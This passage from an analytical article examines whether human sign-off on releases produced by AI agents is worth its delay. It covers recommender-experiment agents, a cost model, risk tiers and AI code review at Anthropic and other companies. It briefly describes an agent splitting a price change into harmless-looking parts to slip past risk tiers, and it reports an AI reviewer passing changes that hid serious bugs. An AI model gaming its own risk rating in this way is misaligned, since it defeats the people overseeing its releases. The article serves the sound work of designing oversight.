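| Share of ideas that qualify for release | 2.7% | 5.1% |

AgentX produces more in total, but an engineer's average release adds about three times as much time in the app as an average AgentX release. Launch reviewers would have to examine about three times as many AgentX releases for the same benefit. If the company doesn't give them more time, they will have less for each release, and approval could become a formality, as it is for many users of coding agents.

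The engineer gives no sample size or period for the figures, so even the ratios are uncertain. The headline gain of 0.561% in app time is the sum of the gains from eight releases, each of which qualified because its measured gain was large enough. Selecting releases this way tends to overstate their gains (the winner's curse), and the sum adds up those errors.

For AutoLR, Zhang and colleagues report nine launch reviews alongside the 1,586 offline evaluations. All nine recorded gains, and in eight of them the total time people spent on content rose by 1.0% to 1.7%. The paper doesn't say how many candidates the engineers sent to live tests, so nobody outside NetEase can calculate a success rate. If the engineers tested 300 candidates, for example, the nine gains could be mostly luck.

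Wang and colleagues report their YouTube results with confidence intervals. They list nine changes on two parts of the site, and six of them significantly improved the metric for YouTube as a whole, by 0.03% to 0.08%. Two of the other three made training faster and only had to avoid doing harm. On the watch page, the agents' improvements did better on average than 64% of the launches that engineers had produced by hand in the previous six months. This comparison leaves out the agents' and engineers' unsuccessful attempts.

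The YouTube agent's method also risks selection bias. The agent checks live metrics every day and keeps the tests that seem most promising, so the early results of those tests will usually be too high. Measuring the final version on newly assigned users would remove this bias, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether the engineers did so.

### The missing comparison

To find out what sign-off adds, a company would have to run the same system with and without it. None of the four papers on AgentX, A/B Agent, AutoLR and YouTube's system reports such a comparison. Two of the teams tested other parts of their systems. Jiang and colleagues removed their agent's knowledge base and parts of its search method, one at a time, and measured how much the quality of its proposals fell. YouTube's researchers varied the language model, its instructions and the history it could see. Zhang and colleagues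 acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of any component of AutoLR.

Comparing the companies doesn't show which way of dividing the decision works better, because their products, users, metrics and traffic all differ. If NetEase has fewer bad releases than Kuaishou, the reason could be the Launch Review or NetEase's smaller, simpler app.

A company could test sign-off directly by randomly dividing the results that satisfy its rule. Half would go to a named person for approval, and the other half would go straight to release. For each release, the company would keep some users on the old version for a few months to measure the real effect.

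This would require many decisions. Suppose 20% of releases are useless or harmful without sign-off and 10% with it. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, the company would need about 200 decisions in each group to detect the difference. At AgentX's rate of ten launchable results in three weeks, the 400 decisions would take more than two years.

A smaller study could look only at disagreements between the agent and the reviewers. The agent would record its verdict before the launch review, and the company would follow up every case where the reviewers decided differently. The three models that failed Kuaishou's launch review after positive tests would have been good candidates. If none of them posed a serious risk, the company could have kept each one running for a small share of users for a few months to find out whether the reviewers were right to reject it.

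In the table below, "not named" means the authors describe their system without identifying an approver. "Not established" means the descriptions of PILOT and the Ranking Engineer Agent cited above do not answer the question.

| System | Who admits a change to live testing | Who reads the result | Who judges the benefit | Who authorises full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentX (Kuaishou) | A person approves the idea and creates the test | Agents | An agent, with human review of moderate guardrail damage | Launch review in the study of new models; not named for the three-week trial |
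| A/B Agent (Kuaishou) | Agents choose; people can stop system-level risks | An agent | An agent, using a weighted formula | Not named |
| AutoLR (NetEase) | Engineers | People, since the agents' work ends before the live test | People at the Launch Review | People at the Launch Review |
| Self-evolving system (YouTube) | An agent | An agent collects the metrics; engineers review them | An agent ranks the candidates; engineers review the final metrics | Not named |
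| PILOT | Not established | Fixed programs make the statistical decisions | Not established | Not established |
| Ranking Engineer Agent (Meta) | Not established | An agent analyses the experiments | Not established | Not established |

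## Weighing the delay of sign-off against the cost of a wrong release

A company that can't wait years for a controlled comparison has to estimate what sign-off is worth. Sign-off saves money when the approver stops a harmful release, and costs money when a good release waits for her. On average, it pays when:

q × c × L > (1 − q) × g × d + r

On the left, q is the chance that a change passing the rule is harmful, c is the share of harmful changes the approver stops, and L is the loss from each harmful change that is released. On the right, g is the daily gain from a good change, d is the delay in days, and r is the cost of one review.

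### The price of a three-day wait

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a good change earns the shop $1,000 a day, as the checkout page would if it brought in 200 extra buyers a week at a profit of $35 each. Approval takes three days and a review costs $200. Of the changes that pass the rule, 22% are harmful, and the approver stops 30% of the harmful ones.

Over 100 releases, 78 good changes wait three days each, which costs $234,000, and the reviews cost another $20,000. For that $254,000, the shop avoids 6.6 harmful releases. Sign-off therefore breaks even when a harmful release costs about $38,500. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

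| Changed assumption | Break-even loss per harmful release |
|---|---|
| None | $38,500 |
| The approver stops 5% of harmful changes | $231,000 |
| Only 2% of the changes are harmful | $523,000 |
| Approval takes six hours | $6,000 |
| The approver also rejects 5% of good changes | $254,000 |

The 22% is the false positive risk from the earlier example of 1,000 ideas. It is probably too high for q, because a page with no benefit usually does no harm either. A company should estimate q from releases it later regretted, and many companies will find it closer to 2%.

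The right value for c is even less certain. If c is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's study, the break-even loss is about $85,000. Software can also stop some harmful changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's finding that an AI reviewer could have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai failures. A company that already uses such a reviewer should count in c only the harmful changes that the reviewer misses and a person stops.

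Waiting makes up 92% of the cost of sign-off in the example, so a faster approval may be a better remedy than no approval. The approver can try the page and question the rule while the test is still running, which leaves only the result for the last day. The shop can also keep the test going while it waits. Half the customers then keep the new page, and the delay costs only the gain from the other half. (For the same reason, L should include only the harm that the full release adds.)

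The delay may also be shorter than three days. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the average time to add a change to the company's code fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours after an agent took over 58% of the approvals. If sign-off delayed a release by that difference, about 18 hours, the shop's break-even loss would be about $12,000. The reported times are Vercel's own figures, and approving code is a different decision from approving a release.

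### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is good changes that the approver wrongly refuses. If she refuses a share w of them, and each would have earned V over its lifetime, the condition becomes:

q × c × L > (1 − q) × (g × d + w × V) + r

A change that earns $1,000 a day for a year is worth $365,000. Refusing 5% of such changes costs the shop about $14,200 per release, more than five times the combined cost of the delay and the review. If those refusals lead only to a second two-week test, the cost falls to about $550 per release. An approver with doubts should therefore usually ask for more evidence instead of rejecting the change.

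The formula also uses averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million the same as a certain loss of $100,000, even though losing $10 million could put a small company out of business. And it assumes people behave the same with or without an approver. Teams might prepare their changes more carefully because they expect questions, or less carefully because they expect the approver to find the mistakes. The formula also leaves out the value of having someone answer for the outcome.

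### How rollback changes the loss

For a single fault, the loss is roughly:

L = s × h × t + K

Here s is the share of customers exposed, h is the daily harm if everyone is exposed, t is the number of days until the rollback, and K is the harm that remains after it.

Suppose the new checkout page mishandles discount codes, and the test missed this because no code was valid at the time. The shop then issues a code to everyone, and the fault costs $20,000 a day. If nobody notices for three days, the loss is $60,000, enough to justify sign-off in the original example. A monitor that switches the page back after two hours would reduce the loss to about $1,700. Issuing the code to only 10% of customers at first would reduce it further, to about $170.

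A small harm that goes unnoticed can cost more than a large one that is caught quickly. A fake countdown on a shop's page might lose only $500 a day in customers who don't return, but if no monitor detects it, the loss reaches $100,000 after 200 days. An approver is most useful for faults that are hard to detect quickly, because ramps and rollbacks already reduce the cost of the rest.

Irreversible harm raises K, which a fast rollback can't reduce. If a page exposes customers' addresses and each exposure costs $50, a week at full release costs $2.5 million. Starting at 1% limits the first week's loss to $25,000, but only if someone finds the leak before the rollout expands. At full release, sign-off would be worth its cost even if the approver stopped only 5% of harmful changes.

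### Which changes need a person

A single policy for all releases would be wrong for most of them, because L varies so much. The shop can let its pre-registered rule release small, reversible changes automatically and require sign-off where the loss is likely to be large or the metrics can't measure it.

| Kind of change | Example at the shop | Who releases it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible | A shorter address form | The rule | The monitor would catch most serious faults, and a rollback would undo them |
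| Prices | A new delivery fee | A named person | Orders at a wrong price remain after a rollback |
| Privacy | Sharing addresses with an advertiser | A named person | The shop can't recall the data |
| Safety | A simpler age check for knives | A named person | Injuries are too rare to appear in a test |
| Vulnerable users | A "pay later" button | A named person | Purchases by people who can't afford them count as success |

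For the last three kinds, customers bear much of the harm. A shop that enters only its own losses in the formula will set L too low and may conclude that sign-off is unnecessary. It should include customers' losses too, or require sign-off without a calculation.

The approver should also review a random sample of the automatic releases some months later, when returns and complaints have come in. Suppose the rule releases 200 changes a year and she reviews 40. If 20% of them have a hidden fault and she finds half of those faults, she is almost certain to find at least one. If only 3% have one, the chance is about 45%. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a common kind of harm but can easily miss a rare one.

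### Who may assign a change to a tier

If the team that wants to release a change also decides how risky it is, the tiers offer little protection. The same is true if an agent rates the risk of its own change, because it could split a price change into five parts that each look harmless.

The head of product should write the criteria, and a program should apply them wherever it can, for example by sending any change to the price list to a named person. Anyone on the team, including an agent, may move a change to a stricter tier, but only someone outside the team may move it to a looser one, and that person must give a written reason. Any change that fits no category needs sign-off, and so does any edit to the criteria.

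Software teams have a similar arrangement with code owners, who are responsible for particular parts of the code. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* advises companies to give every part a human owner and keep the owners' credentials away from agents. It also recommends cancelling an approval when someone adds new code.

### Are people the bottleneck?

Anthropic, which sells coding agents, claims in *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* that the "human-speed steps" around building software have replaced the building itself as the constraint. Agents finish in hours, while exceptions wait for committees that meet weekly or monthly.

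The claim that sign-off causes too much delay is weak for ship decisions because few ideas reach that stage. Over three weeks, AgentX's 374 ideas produced 10 results that qualified for release. One person spending half an hour on each decision could make all 10 in five hours.

The test takes much longer than the decision. Suppose the shop needs ten days to build the checkout page, six weeks to test it and three days to approve it, for a total of 55 days. An agent that builds the page in one day reduces the total to 46. Removing sign-off would save only three more days, and the test would still take six weeks because an agent can't make customers arrive any faster.

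An approver can still become a bottleneck if she has too much other work. In a standard queueing model with requests arriving at random, a request that needs a half-hour review gets an answer in about one working hour if she spends half her time on reviews, and in five hours if she spends 90% of her time on them. If a company doubles its launches without adding approvers, the delay can therefore far more than double.

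The claim is much stronger for code, since every proposed change normally needs a review. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), changes entering Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. If people spent five minutes on each change, more than 300 of them would have to read code all day.

### Code review under a productivity target

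*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through such an increase. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds the change to the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

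Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| At least one review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
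| Approval by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but if most were a formality, the company got the worst combination in the cost model, in which changes still wait for a reviewer who is unlikely to stop a harmful one. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merging.

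The share of merged changes that developers later reverted didn't rise. This is some evidence that the company could manage with less human review, at least for faults that show up quickly. The AI reviewers may also have made up for the missing human ones. He and colleagues warn that the revert rate misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that a growing number of changes can dilute it.

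They advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. This follows the same principle as a pre-registered rule, and it is better than letting overloaded reviewers decide case by case how much to read.

AI reviewers don't necessarily ease the load on human reviewers. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation between using AI review and finding it easier to keep up, although developers said it helped with quality and speed. Teams may adopt AI review because they are already overloaded, which would hide a benefit.

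Unreviewed code is also common in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. Maintainers can read a change without recording a review, so the share that nobody checked is probably lower.

People can approve a high volume of changes when conditions are favourable. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in which Anthropic's engineers approved all of the more than 3,000 changes Claude wrote to speed up the company's apps. The team says that none caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. But speed is easy to measure, and the engineers put risky changes behind feature flags, so the lack of incidents doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code.

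### Tiered approval at Anthropic

In November 2026, Anthropic began selling Claude Ship, a set of agents that can review, fix and approve pull requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) explains that each customer writes an approval policy in a file stored with the code. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person to approve others. If the customer also turns on automatic merging, a change can enter the code without human involvement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

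The Claude Code team sorts code changes by risk level, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's account. One AI classifier reads each change and sets its level, and a second can flag the change for review by another person even if the level doesn't require it.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
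| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive parts such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It measures how long changes wait for people, and uses reverts and incidents as guardrails. Wang points out that if reverts and incidents rise, the team has only moved the work from reviewing to repairing.

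From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. The total harm depends on the number of reverts and on how much harm each reverted change did, and Anthropic has published neither.

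The figures also don't isolate the effect of removing human approval. They compare one team with itself over a few months, without a control group, and the team used several other checks. A larger share of trivial changes would lower the revert rate by itself. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes Anthropic's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode before requiring Claude's approval for merging. A customer can use that time to compare Claude's verdicts with those of its reviewers.

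One weakness is that Claude writes most of the team's code and also reviews it. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) checked his records of 51 changes that Claude had passed and a second model had then reviewed. The second model found what he considered a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one developer's records, and he may have asked for a second review mainly when he had doubts. Still, a company that removes the human approver has good reason to use a reviewer built on a different model.

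### Merging code and shipping it

Merging a change doesn't always release it to users. The Claude Code team usually puts new behaviour behind a feature flag and gives it to Anthropic's employees first. According to Willison, the team ships only the features that those employees keep using. An addition behind a flag can merge without human approval at little risk because the decision to release it comes later.

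Other changes reach users with the next version of the software, without a separate decision. That is fine for a corrected spelling mistake. But a company that lets agents merge code should find out which changes reach users this way, or it may accidentally leave some of its ship decisions to the agents.

Code review and release approval also need different tiers. Code reviewers mainly check whether a change works and whether it could break something else, and a revert rate measures how often they were wrong. The person who approves a release decides whether customers should have the change at all. The text of a fake countdown is only wording, which is low risk in the Claude Code team's table, and a new delivery fee may be a single number in a settings file. The shop should classify both by their effect on customers, however little code they contain.
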